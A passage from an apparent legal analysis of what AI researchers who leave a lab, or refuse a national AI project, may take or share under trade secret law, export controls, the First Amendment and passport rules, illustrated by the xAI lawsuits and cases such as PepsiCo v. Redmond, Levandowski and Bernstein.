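Section 16600 protects a researcher's right to move to another lab, but not to bring the old lab's code or use its confidential training methods there. The Edwards court declined to decide whether a noncompete could be valid when an employer needed it to protect trade secrets. Mondaq (2008) notes that courts had been sceptical of that exception in more recent decisions, treating it mainly as confirmation that companies can protect real secrets by contract. A lab that cannot stop a researcher from joining a rival can still sue over the alleged theft of trade secrets, as xAI has done.

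The distinction is harder to apply to what researchers remember. English courts sometimes allow a noncompete because an employee may be unable to separate confidential knowledge from ordinary experience. California instead leaves employers to sue over particular secrets, which protects employees' freedom to change jobs but can leave them unsure how much of their own expertise they may use. People leaving a classified project would face stricter limits, because they could start at a commercial lab the next day and still commit a crime by telling their new colleagues what had worked.

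## xAI's lawsuits over departing researchers and the law of trade secrets

Elon Musk's xAI brought two trade secret lawsuits in 2025 over staff leaving for OpenAI. It first sued an engineer, Xuechen Li, and obtained an order that temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. It then sued OpenAI and lost. The cases are a useful guide to what researchers who refused a classified project could safely take to a new employer. However, both began with accusations of copying files, which most people who leave a lab never face.

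### The case against Li

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and helped train its Grok model. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he sold about $7 million of his shares in the summer of 2025. On 25 July, the day he received the last of the money, he allegedly copied confidential files from his work laptop to his own storage. He resigned three days later to join OpenAI, and on his last day he signed a certificate that he had returned everything.

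xAI noticed the copying on 11 August, during a routine check of its security logs. It claims that Li, with his criminal lawyer present, admitted in writing that he had taken the files and tried to hide it by deleting logs and renaming files. He then agreed to let investigators search his accounts but left out the password to the most important one. He had changed it a week earlier and said he could not remember it. All this is xAI's version.

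xAI sued under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA), a federal law that lets companies sue over stolen secrets, and for breach of contract. Under the DTSA, information is a trade secret if it meets two conditions. Its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because competitors do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Misappropriation includes acquiring a secret by improper means, such as theft or breaking a promise of secrecy, and disclosing or using it without consent. Discovering the same thing independently is lawful, and so is working it out by studying a product on sale.

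Unpublished source code easily qualifies as a trade secret if the company protects it, and xAI says it restricted access, trained staff in security and made every employee sign a confidentiality agreement. If Li copied the code as alleged, he could be liable even if he never showed it to anyone, because acquiring a trade secret improperly is enough.

On 2 September 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ordered Li to surrender his devices and accounts for inspection (*Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, 2025). Until xAI confirmed that he no longer had any of its confidential information, he could not hold any role in generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor, or even discuss generative AI with a competitor's employees, suppliers or customers. Li's lawyer had conceded that the judge would issue some such order,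 according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025), so the order is weak evidence of how xAI's claims would do at trial.

The FBI searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued and took his phones and computers, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a post by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden. Li declined to answer many of xAI's questions because the answers might incriminate him, and Lin allowed him to refuse question by question. As of late November 2026, it appears that prosecutors have not charged him and the civil case has not gone to trial.

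### The case against OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI on 24 September 2025. It pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, and claimed that OpenAI had recruited them to obtain Grok's source code, the design of xAI's computing clusters and its methods for building data centres. OpenAI replied that it had never acquired or used any of this, and that Musk was suing to distract attention from the failures of his own AI company.

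Lin dismissed the complaint on 24 February 2026 but let xAI try again. She went through the eight employees one by one, as *OpenAI defeats xAI's trade secrets lawsuit* recounts:

- Two allegedly took source code while they were in touch with an OpenAI recruiter, but xAI did not claim that the recruiter had told them to.
- Two kept work chats on their devices.
- One refused to sign certificates about confidential information.
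- One tried and failed to get into xAI's files after starting at OpenAI.
- Two "simply left".

Lin thought xAI might have claims against "a couple of" these people, according to Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*, but xAI had sued only OpenAI and had not alleged any wrongdoing by OpenAI itself. xAI's earlier success against Li made its case against OpenAI harder, because OpenAI had withdrawn his job offer. He never worked there, so xAI could not plausibly claim that OpenAI had used his files through him. Beck Reed Riden warns other companies that an early win against an employee can weaken a later case against the new employer.

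xAI asked for six months to investigate before filing again. Lin refused, saying it should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). xAI's next version relied on a presentation that Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. On 15 June 2026 Lin dismissed that too, this time without permission to amend. Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* reports that xAI had failed to show that Li disclosed any secrets in the presentation. Nor had it shown that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, as Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) adds. Only an appeal could now revive the case.

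Lin reasoned in June that asking new recruits to talk about their past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). This reasoning helps anyone who hires from a rival, but it protects the employer more than the recruit. A candidate who reveals a secret in an interview may still be liable for disclosing it, even if the interviewers did not know it was secret.

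If the case had continued, xAI would have had to prove that stolen material affected OpenAI's models. Beck Reed Riden doubts that anyone could do this from outside, since even the labs do not fully understand how their models work. The best precedent is *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), in which a new self-driving car company demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after an employee left WeRide. An expert testified that nobody could have developed the technology independently in that time, and the judge issued an injunction. A start-up founded by people who had refused a national project could face the same suspicion if it caught up with their old lab very quickly. However, rapid progress may be weaker evidence of theft now that AI agents write so much code.

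### Secrets and ordinary skill

Employees may use the general knowledge, skill and experience they gained in a job, even if the employer paid for all of it. Courts separate this from trade secrets case by case, considering how specific the information is, how widely people in the field know it, and how much effort it took to develop.

Labs write confidentiality terms as broadly as they can. xAI's definition of confidential information includes "know-how" and any non-public information that a competitor could use against it, which could cover almost everything a researcher learns there. But a company cannot turn ordinary skill into a trade secret by contract. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeals court struck down confidentiality terms as a de facto noncompete because they were so broad that they would have kept Brown out of securities trading, his own field.

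The clearest trade secret case is a researcher leaving with a copied file, such as training code, because the lab can identify what they took and may be able to prove it from its logs. Even if published papers describe most of the techniques in the file, the particular combination may be secret.

Whether a researcher can reuse a remembered hyperparameter at another lab depends on how secret it is and how hard it is to find. Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training begins, such as how far the model adjusts after each batch of data. Having memorised the setting is not in itself a defence. In *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker* (1999), the Supreme Court of Washington State held that a memorised client list deserved the same protection as a written one. If a lab spent millions of dollars finding an unusual setting and kept it secret, a researcher who used it at another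 lab would probably be misappropriating it. The answer would be different if a Chinese lab had published a similar value, or if any competent team could find it with a few cheap experiments.

Knowledge that an approach failed can also be a trade secret. The official commentary on the model law that nearly every state has adopted gives the example of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work. Yet people who know an approach failed can hardly ignore that knowledge in their next job. In *Waymo v. Uber*, a dispute over self-driving cars, Judge William Alsup asked whether an engineer was supposed to have a lobotomy before starting the next job. Researchers would face less legal risk if they proposed a different experiment without telling new colleagues exactly what their old lab had tried and why it had failed.

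A researcher's sense of which experiments are worth running is normally a skill they can take anywhere, and it may be the most valuable thing a senior researcher has to offer. People acquire this tacit knowledge by doing the work and cannot fully write it down, so a lab would have great difficulty identifying it as a secret in court. The exception would be a hunch based on a particular unpublished result, such as a chart showing that a new method improves as models grow. The researcher might honestly regard this as judgement, while the old employer regarded it as the use of its data.

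These distinctions can be hard to apply at work. Someone who has spent five years at one lab may not remember which ideas came from papers, colleagues or internal experiments. The main things to avoid are specific numbers, code and results, and a researcher can usually still do the job without them.

### Can a court block the job itself?

Some courts have barred employees who had not revealed any trade secrets from taking a new job. These courts relied on the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which allows a court to restrict a new job if the employee could not avoid using the old employer's secrets in it.

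The leading case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond ran PepsiCo's business in California and knew its pricing, marketing and distribution plans for the coming year. In November 1994 he accepted a job at Quaker Oats, which made the rival sports drink Gatorade. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no noncompete, and PepsiCo did not prove that he had taken any documents. A federal judge in Illinois nevertheless kept him from starting until May 1995. The appeals court agreed, because it thought he could not make decisions about Gatorade without relying on what he knew of PepsiCo's plans. It also held his lack of candour about the new job against him.

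Redmond's knowledge concerned one sales year and would soon be out of date, so a delay of a few months protected most of what PepsiCo wanted to protect. AI researchers know their lab's plans in similar detail, but a lab that invoked the same doctrine against them would probably ask for a longer delay. A judge would then have to decide how long the lab's methods remained valuable.

A California appeals court rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). Douglas Whyte, a vice president of sales at the lockmaker Schlage, had left for a competitor, Kwikset. The court reasoned that the doctrine would impose a noncompete the employee had never agreed to, and that section 16600, California's ban on noncompetes, would have voided one even if the employee had agreed. Employers in California must therefore show that someone has misused a trade secret or actually threatens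 to.

Congress took a position between the two when it passed the DTSA. Federal judges can forbid threatened misappropriation, but they cannot use the Act to "prevent a person from entering into an employment relationship". Any conditions they place on a job must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation "and not merely on the information the person knows". These limits, like the Act's protection for state bans such as California's, apply only to orders under the DTSA, so an employer in Illinois can still sue under state law and rely on PepsiCo.

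The order against Li nearly amounted to a ban on working at OpenAI, since a generative AI engineer has little other work to do there. Unlike the order against Redmond, it followed alleged copying. It was supposed to end when the files were deleted, but xAI had to confirm the deletion, which gave the company some influence over how long Li stayed out of work. For a researcher in California, the best protection against such an order is to take no company material when leaving. A project that moved its staff to another state might again expose them to a court that accepted inevitable disclosure.

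### When it becomes a crime

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes two kinds of trade secret theft federal crimes. Ordinary theft carries up to ten years in prison per count. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly took a trade secret, intended to benefit someone other than the owner, and knew or intended that the theft would harm the owner. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years and requires proof that the defendant knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls.

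Anthony Levandowski is the best-known engineer to be convicted of a crime after a civil dispute over trade secrets. He helped lead Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo, and left in January 2016 to found a company that Uber soon bought. Waymo sued Uber in 2017, alleging that he had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving. Judge William Alsup ordered Uber to keep him away from its work on lidar, the laser sensors at the centre of the dispute, and Uber dismissed him within weeks. The companies settled in February 2018, and Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million.

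A grand jury charged Levandowski with 33 counts of theft and attempted theft in 2019. He pleaded guilty to one, which concerned an internal document tracking the project's goals and technical problems. Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison in August 2020 but let him delay serving it until the pandemic eased, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before he had served any of it. A separate arbitration over his contracts left him owing Google about $179 million, and he filed for bankruptcy.

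Linwei Ding's case is closer to what the government would fear from researchers who refused to join a national project and went abroad. Ding, a Chinese citizen, worked on software for Google's AI data centres. In 2022 and 2023 he moved more than a thousand pages of confidential files on Google's chips and supercomputers to a personal account, partly by pasting their contents into a notes application and saving them as PDFs. At the time, he was negotiating to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founding another. He had applied to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai, which helped prosecutors argue that he meant to benefit the Chinese state.

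In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, leaving the sentence to the judge. Sentences in other trade secret cases have varied widely. Beck Reed Riden mentions Xiaorong You, a chemist who received 14 years for stealing formulas for can coatings, and Klaus Pflugbeil, who received two years for conspiring to send an electric vehicle company's secrets.

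These people copied documents or data, which left evidence behind. Prosecutors have also accused a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. Convicting someone who had only remembered an experiment would be much harder, because the government would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the remembered information was a trade secret and that the defendant knew it.

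Going abroad adds to the risk. The Act treats a lab that a foreign government owns or controls as an instrument of that government, and it makes no exception for allies. A researcher who took files to a state-backed lab in the Gulf could therefore be charged with espionage, while one who took them to a private start-up in Paris would more likely be charged with ordinary theft.

### Who would own the secrets after a takeover?

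If the government took over a lab, who could enforce its trade secrets would depend on how the takeover worked. If the government bought the lab's shares or took control of its board, the company would still own its secrets, and its former employees would still owe it the same duties. If the company became a contractor, it would normally keep the methods it had developed with its own money and license them to the government. If the government took the secrets themselves, the lab could claim compensation, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, that trade secrets can be property. To enforce employees' confidentiality agreements, the government might also need the lab to transfer its rights under them.

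A merger of the leading labs (form B) would make it harder for departing researchers to defend themselves in court. At present, a former OpenAI researcher who recognises a method at a new company may be able to argue that it came from a former Google employee. That argument would not help if the same project owned both labs' secrets. The project could also compare a rival's work with confidential records from every merged lab.

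Refusing to join the project would not break any trade secret law. But researchers from a lab that the project absorbed would know the lab's older methods, and the company could sue them if they used those methods elsewhere. The government could also act even if it did not own the secrets, because the Economic Espionage Act lets the Attorney General seek an injunction against a violation and lets prosecutors bring charges over a private company's secrets.

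Researchers who refused to join the project would not see its new methods, so they could not misuse them. If they later found the same methods independently, trade secret law would allow them to use what they had found. But classified information has its own rules, which do not depend on who owns it.

Trade secret law also might not protect a system that the government never sold. The statute covers secrets related to a product or service used, or intended for use, in interstate or foreign commerce. In 2012 an appeals court overturned the federal conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a Goldman Sachs programmer who had copied the bank's trading software, because the bank had built it only for its own use. Congress broadened the law that year. The methods behind Claude or ChatGPT would clearly qualify because both are on sale, but a purely military model might not.

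The DTSA gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover telling a journalist, and it would not help much if a researcher's complaint was that the project was dangerous but legal.

### How weak claims discourage hiring

xAI lost its case against OpenAI, but Li lost his job offer before any court had decided whether he did anything wrong. The timing is uncertain, since one of Beck Reed Riden's posts has OpenAI withdrawing the offer soon after he accepted it and another puts this after the restraining order. Either way, a company can decide that a recruit is not worth the trouble long before a judge decides whether the claim is any good.

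A trade secret case can cost each side millions of dollars, which OpenAI can easily afford but a small start-up may not be able to. A researcher paying for their own lawyer is even worse off, and may also have to hand over personal devices. OpenAI described xAI's request for a six-month pause as an attempt to "bully" former employees, some of whom had apparently done nothing except change jobs. The DTSA lets a court award legal fees against a company that sues in bad faith, but courts rarely do so because judges usually require proof that the claim was hopeless and the motive improper.

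Research on patents suggests that the threat of a lawsuit keeps people in their jobs. Martin Ganco, Rosemarie Ziedonis and Rajshree Agarwal (2015) studied inventors in the American semiconductor industry and found that employers with a reputation for suing over patents kept more of their star inventors, although the very best still tended to leave. Trade secret suits might have a larger effect than patent suits, because the company can name the employee as a defendant. Still, the frontier labs have continued to hire from one another since xAI sued.

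New employers can reduce the risk by telling recruits in writing to bring nothing with them, keeping them off closely related work for a while and recording how the team reached its results. These precautions also make recruits less useful at first. A large lab can put a recruit on another project for six months, but a start-up that hired a researcher for one skill might have no other work for them.

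The government would be a more intimidating opponent than xAI. It can withstand losing a case, and it can seek search warrants on much weaker evidence than a conviction requires. Many potential employers also want its contracts, so a company might turn a refuser away to avoid annoying its largest customer. But a civil suit would require the project to describe its secrets to the other side's lawyers, and officials might leave a former employee alone rather than confirm in court which methods mattered.

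## Export controls on what a researcher may teach or do for foreigners

Export controls protect the government's interests, so officials can forbid a researcher to share some kinds of knowledge with foreigners even if the researcher's old employer doesn't object. Trade secret law mainly protects companies, which can choose not to sue. In October 2022 the US government also restricted the work itself, barring Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. The rule did not mention AI researchers, but it shows that a government can quickly restrict its people's work abroad by changing a regulation.

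### The chip rule of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs most American export controls, issued the rule on 7 October. It required "U.S. persons" to have a licence to support the development or production of certain chips in China (BIS, 2022). This requirement took effect on 12 October, so people already doing such work had five days to stop.

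The term "US person" covers American citizens, permanent residents and refugees wherever they are, American companies, and anyone in the United States. A green-card holder working in Shanghai therefore needed a licence to help a Chinese chip factory. A Chinese engineer on a work visa in California also needed one, but could do the same job without a licence after returning to China.

Export controls usually follow American goods or know-how, but this rule applied even to an American servicing a Japanese machine. Its legal basis was narrow, because Congress had only let the Commerce Department restrict Americans' support for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence. BCLP, a law firm, notes that the weapons restrictions had existed for years before BIS expanded them in March 2021. In 2022 BIS "informed" the public that work on advanced chips could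 involve support for such weapons. The connection between repairing an etching machine and building a missile is remote, but nobody appears to have challenged this reasoning in court.

McPherson (2022), in *Is Your Position Now Subject to a BIS License?*, warned that the rule "goes beyond what can be exported" and affects what individuals may do. Many companies stopped the affected work before working out the details. According to press reports at the time, ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. American toolmakers withdrew staff from YMTC, a memory-chip maker in Wuhan, and the Chinese toolmaker Naura told its American engineers to stop development work.

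The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Many were born in China and became American citizens while working in Silicon Valley. They could resign, apply for a licence that BIS would probably refuse, or give up their citizenship. Gerald Yin, who founded the toolmaker AMEC, stayed, and the company's reports later listed him as Chinese instead of American.

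*Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (BIS, 2023) narrowed the rule a year later. The current version is *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* in the eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations. It mainly covers people who approve or deliver shipments to advanced Chinese factories, or who service the equipment there, and exempts clerical staff. It also exempts employees of companies based in the United States or most allied countries, unless a Chinese company owns most of their employer, so an American may now do work for ASML that would be prohibited at Naura.

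A similar rule for AI would therefore probably let Americans join Mistral but not Moonshot. The chip rule also suggests that such a rule could work without prosecutions. Within days, companies told their American staff to stop, and some went further than BIS later required.

### When a conversation is an export

Most export controls concern particular items. The Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) puts the sensitive items on the Commerce Control List. Unlisted technology can go to most countries without a licence, unless the recipient is under sanctions or will use it for a forbidden purpose such as making weapons.

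Sending listed technology abroad is an export. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Export* also counts releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States, which is known as a deemed export. Officials treat the release as an export to the country where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, so a Chinese citizen who later became a permanent resident of Canada counts as Canadian. Releases to US green-card holders and refugees are exempt, according to University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports*.

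BIS's *Release* covers sharing technology in speech or writing, and letting someone inspect an item closely enough to learn the technology. An engineer who explains a listed process to a foreign colleague in Palo Alto may need the same licence as someone who sends the instructions to that colleague's home country. The company applies for the licence and may wait weeks or months for an answer. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

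The definition in Code of Federal Regulations (2014) was broader and included applying abroad "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States". Read literally, it could have covered an engineer who worked alone in a foreign laboratory and solved a problem with listed know-how learned in the United States. BIS dropped the phrase when it rewrote the definitions in 2016, and could probably restore it without going to Congress.

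The regulations exclude published information, including papers, books and anything posted on the open internet. They also exclude the results of fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics that the researchers intend to publish and have accepted no restrictions on publishing. President Reagan made this exclusion national policy in 1985, when officials worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American universities.

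The fundamental research exclusion covers what a project produces but not everything it uses, so a controlled blueprint lent by a sponsor stays controlled. Company research can also qualify if the company intends to publish the results. But frontier labs now publish little about how they train their best models, so they could rarely use the exclusion if training methods were added to the export control list.

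### Professor Roth and the arms regulations

The State Department runs a separate system for weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. It restricts the release of "technical data" on anything on the US Munitions List. According to JD Supra, releasing such data to a foreigner counts as an export to every country where that person is or has been a citizen or permanent resident. Releasing it to a French citizen who was born Iranian would therefore count as an export to Iran as well as France.

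The arms regulations also restrict "defence services", meaning help with designing, making or using a weapon, including training. An American who trains foreigners to build a listed weapon needs approval even if all the teaching material is public. This is much stricter than the Commerce rules, which normally let researchers share published information freely.

J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, went to prison for breaking these rules. He was working on a US Air Force contract to use plasma, an electrically charged gas, to control drones in flight. He let two graduate students, one from China and one from Iran, see technical data from the project. He also took project data on a trip to China in 2006, although the university's export control officer had warned him about it.

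In 2008 a jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, wire fraud and 15 counts of exporting defence articles and services without a licence. A judge sentenced him to four years. Roth argued that the work was too preliminary to count as weapons data, but an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2011. It held that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was illegal, but not that he knew the data was on the Munitions List.

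Roth had agreed to do military work with restrictions on foreigners and then ignored a direct warning, so his case is weak evidence of the risk to a professor doing ordinary AI research. But it shows that a scientist can go to prison for what he lets his own students see on an American campus.

### What is controlled in AI at the end of 2026

The control list covers advanced AI chips and the technology for making them, but has no entry for the weights of AI models or for methods of training them. The Biden administration created an entry for weights in January 2025, in the rule that would also have capped chip sales to most countries, but the entry lasted only until November 2026.

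Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the control covered the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS thought no existing model met that threshold, but Grok 4, released that July, used about five times that amount by outside estimates. The control exempted weights that anyone could download and closed models trained with less compute than the best open ones. It did not cover a model's architecture or other code, and at least some permanent employees could have seen the weights without a deemed-export licence. The control would therefore have made it hard to move a model abroad but would have had less effect on the people who built it.

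The Trump administration told officials in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. It did not formally repeal the rule at the time, and the law firm Pillsbury warned in 2026 that companies might still be liable for breaking it. The repeal took effect on 19 November 2026 and removed the control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

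The repeal came in a new rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely. A supplier now needs a licence to send such chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows the centre will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, well below what a frontier lab needs. The licence requirement can also apply if the data centre's customer is not Chinese but trains models for a Chinese company. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority for all of this, since the agency had supported a bill that would have granted it, the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed.

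### Control by private letter

The government can restrict more than what is on the control list. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order that cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells one company that it needs a licence for something. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and explicitly covered deemed exports. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the government never published the letter in the Federal Register, where new regulations normally appear.

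The letter was on uncertain legal ground, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. It relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but required a licence for foreigners from every country. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority.

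The government eased the order before a court could settle these questions. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes a second letter, dated 26 June, that let certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the government lifted the remaining controls on both models on 30 June. The foreign employees lost access to Mythos 5 for only two weeks, but a national project could use the same kind of letter to keep researchers out for much longer. Winning a lawsuit after two years would not help a researcher whose work had moved on.

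### Limits on working for Chinese labs

No general rule stops Americans from doing AI research for foreigners. They may not knowingly work for military intelligence users in China, Russia and several other countries without a licence, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. In May 2025 BIS reminded Americans that this requirement could cover AI work, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). An American who helps to train a model for a Chinese company may need a licence if they know the model will serve weapons programmes or military intelligence, but a researcher at a commercial Chinese lab may not know who will use the model.

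The government can also put a company on its Entity List. Nobody may then send that company American technology without a licence, even technology that is not on the control list. The government added Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in January 2025. An American could still take a job there but could not bring any unpublished American training methods, so they would be a less valuable recruit.

Congress has considered going further. In 2024 a House committee approved the ENFORCE Act, which would have let the Commerce Department control exports of AI systems and require Americans to get a licence before working on such systems with foreigners. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban Americans from doing AI research in China or with Chinese companies, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Neither became law. The bills suggest that lawmakers have noticed the gap, though both were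 aimed at China rather than at labs in allied countries.

### An American who joins a Paris lab

Suppose an American leaves a frontier lab in San Francisco for Mistral or LeCun's AMI. Export law lets her take the job and generally lets her discuss with her French colleagues training methods that are not on the export control list. She would need to be more careful if the company trained models for Chinese customers, or if she knew how to design advanced chips. Trade secret law may still stop her from sharing what her old lab keeps secret.

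If BIS put training methods on the control list and required a licence for every country, a researcher who told a French colleague about one would be exporting it, even if she described it from memory. She could still use published methods and her general skill. She might find it hard to tell which methods were controlled, since a list that could define a chip by its speed could hardly describe every useful way to train a model.

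The government could instead restrict the job itself, as it did for chips. It would need a legal basis, because Congress has not given the Commerce Department power over all work for foreigners. Since December 2022, the export control statute has covered support for foreign "military, security, or intelligence services". Read literally, that might include work for Mistral, which has an agreement with the French armed forces, but using the statute against a close ally would be extraordinary. The department could much more easily argue that frontier research in China helps the Chinese security services.

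The arms regulations would be the government's most powerful tool. If it put frontier AI on the Munitions List, teaching French colleagues to build it could count as a defence service, and she would need approval even to teach published methods. But every American lab would then need the State Department's approval to let a foreign employee see its technical data. This could cripple the companies the government wanted to keep healthy under form A, where some labs are still commercial, but the government would lose much less under form C, where private frontier training is already blocked.

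### A Chinese citizen who moves between two American labs

If a Chinese researcher on a work visa moves from Google to Anthropic, export controls can apply even if he never leaves California, because releasing controlled technology to him can count as a "deemed export" to China. At present he can normally see both companies' training methods without an export licence, because those methods are not on the list of controlled technologies. Anthropic must state in its visa petition whether it needs a licence to release technology to him. It might need one if he worked on some kinds of chip or computer technology, and a licence that Google held for him would not transfer. But the law firm Steptoe pointed out that even the 2022 chip controls made an exception for Chinese nationals outside China, as long as nobody sent the technology to China.

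He would be one of the first people affected by a new control on training methods or weights. The government could exempt existing employees, as it did in the second letter to Anthropic. But such an exemption might cover only people who stayed in their jobs, which would give him a strong reason not to move. A letter to only one lab would instead encourage him to leave, since he could escape its restrictions by joining a competitor that had not received one.

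Labs might also decide that employing foreign researchers involved too much compliance work. The National Law Review warns that companies may have to control access through internal tools and automated agents as well as direct logins. A large lab could build these controls, but a start-up that had taken in people who refused the national project might hire Americans instead.

### A professor who publishes a training method

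An American professor who invents a better training method can publish it and teach it to students from any country. The exclusion for fundamental research also lets her discuss it with her foreign students before the paper comes out. She would lose this protection if she gave a corporate sponsor a veto over publication, but the sponsor can usually review a draft to remove its own secrets.

A researcher who is free to publish her paper would still be barred from teaching it to a Chinese military intelligence agency as a consultant, because the ban on supporting military intelligence has no exception for published knowledge. Unpublished advice on making the paper's method work may also be restricted, even though the paper itself is not.

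BIS could try to remove the exclusions for frontier AI, so that a researcher needed a licence before publishing. Academics post thousands of AI papers a year, so this would affect far more people than a rule about jobs, and officials would have to decide which papers mattered. It would also be the control most likely to fail in court. The government has other powers, outside export law, to make privately discovered knowledge secret.

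### Code, speech and the First Amendment

Daniel Bernstein challenged a licensing rule of this kind in court in 1995. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish the source code with a paper explaining it. Encryption was then on the Munitions List, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued, arguing that source code was speech and that the First Amendment barred officials from requiring a licence to publish it.

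Bernstein won in the district court, and in May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed 2-1 in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no judge to check them. But the court withdrew the opinion that autumn to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the case ended in 2003 without a final ruling. The opinion is therefore a good guide to the arguments but not a binding precedent. However, another appeals court agreed in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

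The professor's paper would be easier to defend than Snuffle because it is written for people to read. Model weights would be harder to defend because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an explanation, and their main use is to run the model. A judge might well treat a control on weights as a rule about a product.

The First Amendment would also give the American in Paris less protection than it gives the professor. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even on how to pursue peaceful aims through international law, but people could still speak independently about the same subjects. The government could use this distinction to argue that publishing a method is protected but teaching it to a particular foreign employer is not. It would have to explain why a French AI company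 should be treated similarly to a terrorist group, and judges might expect considerable evidence.

### Taking away a passport

The Supreme Court has accepted one direct limit on Americans' movement abroad. In December 1979, the State Department revoked the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer living in West Germany. It relied on a regulation that allowed revocation when a citizen's activities abroad were causing, or were likely to cause, serious damage to national security or foreign policy. In *Haig v. Agee*, the Court held 7-2 that Congress had in effect approved this power, and that the government could give Agee a hearing after the revocation instead of before it.

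The words "likely to cause" could cover a researcher planning to rebuild a classified model abroad, but they apply much less well to someone who refused the project and took an ordinary job in Paris. The Court had also ruled in 1958 that the State Department could not deny passports solely because of applicants' political beliefs, so a researcher's objections to the project should not be sufficient grounds for denying one.

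Revoking a passport is also an unreliable way to get someone back. When the government revoked Edward Snowden's in 2013, after he had leaked secret documents and fled to Hong Kong, he was stranded in Moscow, and Russia gave him asylum. Revocation works better before departure, since Americans generally need a valid passport to leave the country legally. Even then, the government might prefer to charge the researcher with an export or trade secret crime, because judges routinely require defendants to surrender their passports while they await trial.

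## The Progressive case and the power to make private knowledge secret

Export controls limit what a researcher may tell foreigners. Secrecy law can forbid sharing information with anyone, including other Americans, but it usually applies only to people with an earlier connection to the government, such as a job or a contract. The main exception is for information about nuclear weapons. In 1979 the government used that exception to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, from printing an article by a journalist who had no clearance.

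### The article and the statute

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, wanted to show that nuclear secrecy did little for national security. He read what scientists had published, interviewed researchers and Energy Department employees, and pieced together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. On 27 February 1979 The Progressive sent the department a copy of his article and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that a significant part of the article was secret and offered to help rewrite those passages so the rest could be published. The magazine refused, and on 8 March the government sued.

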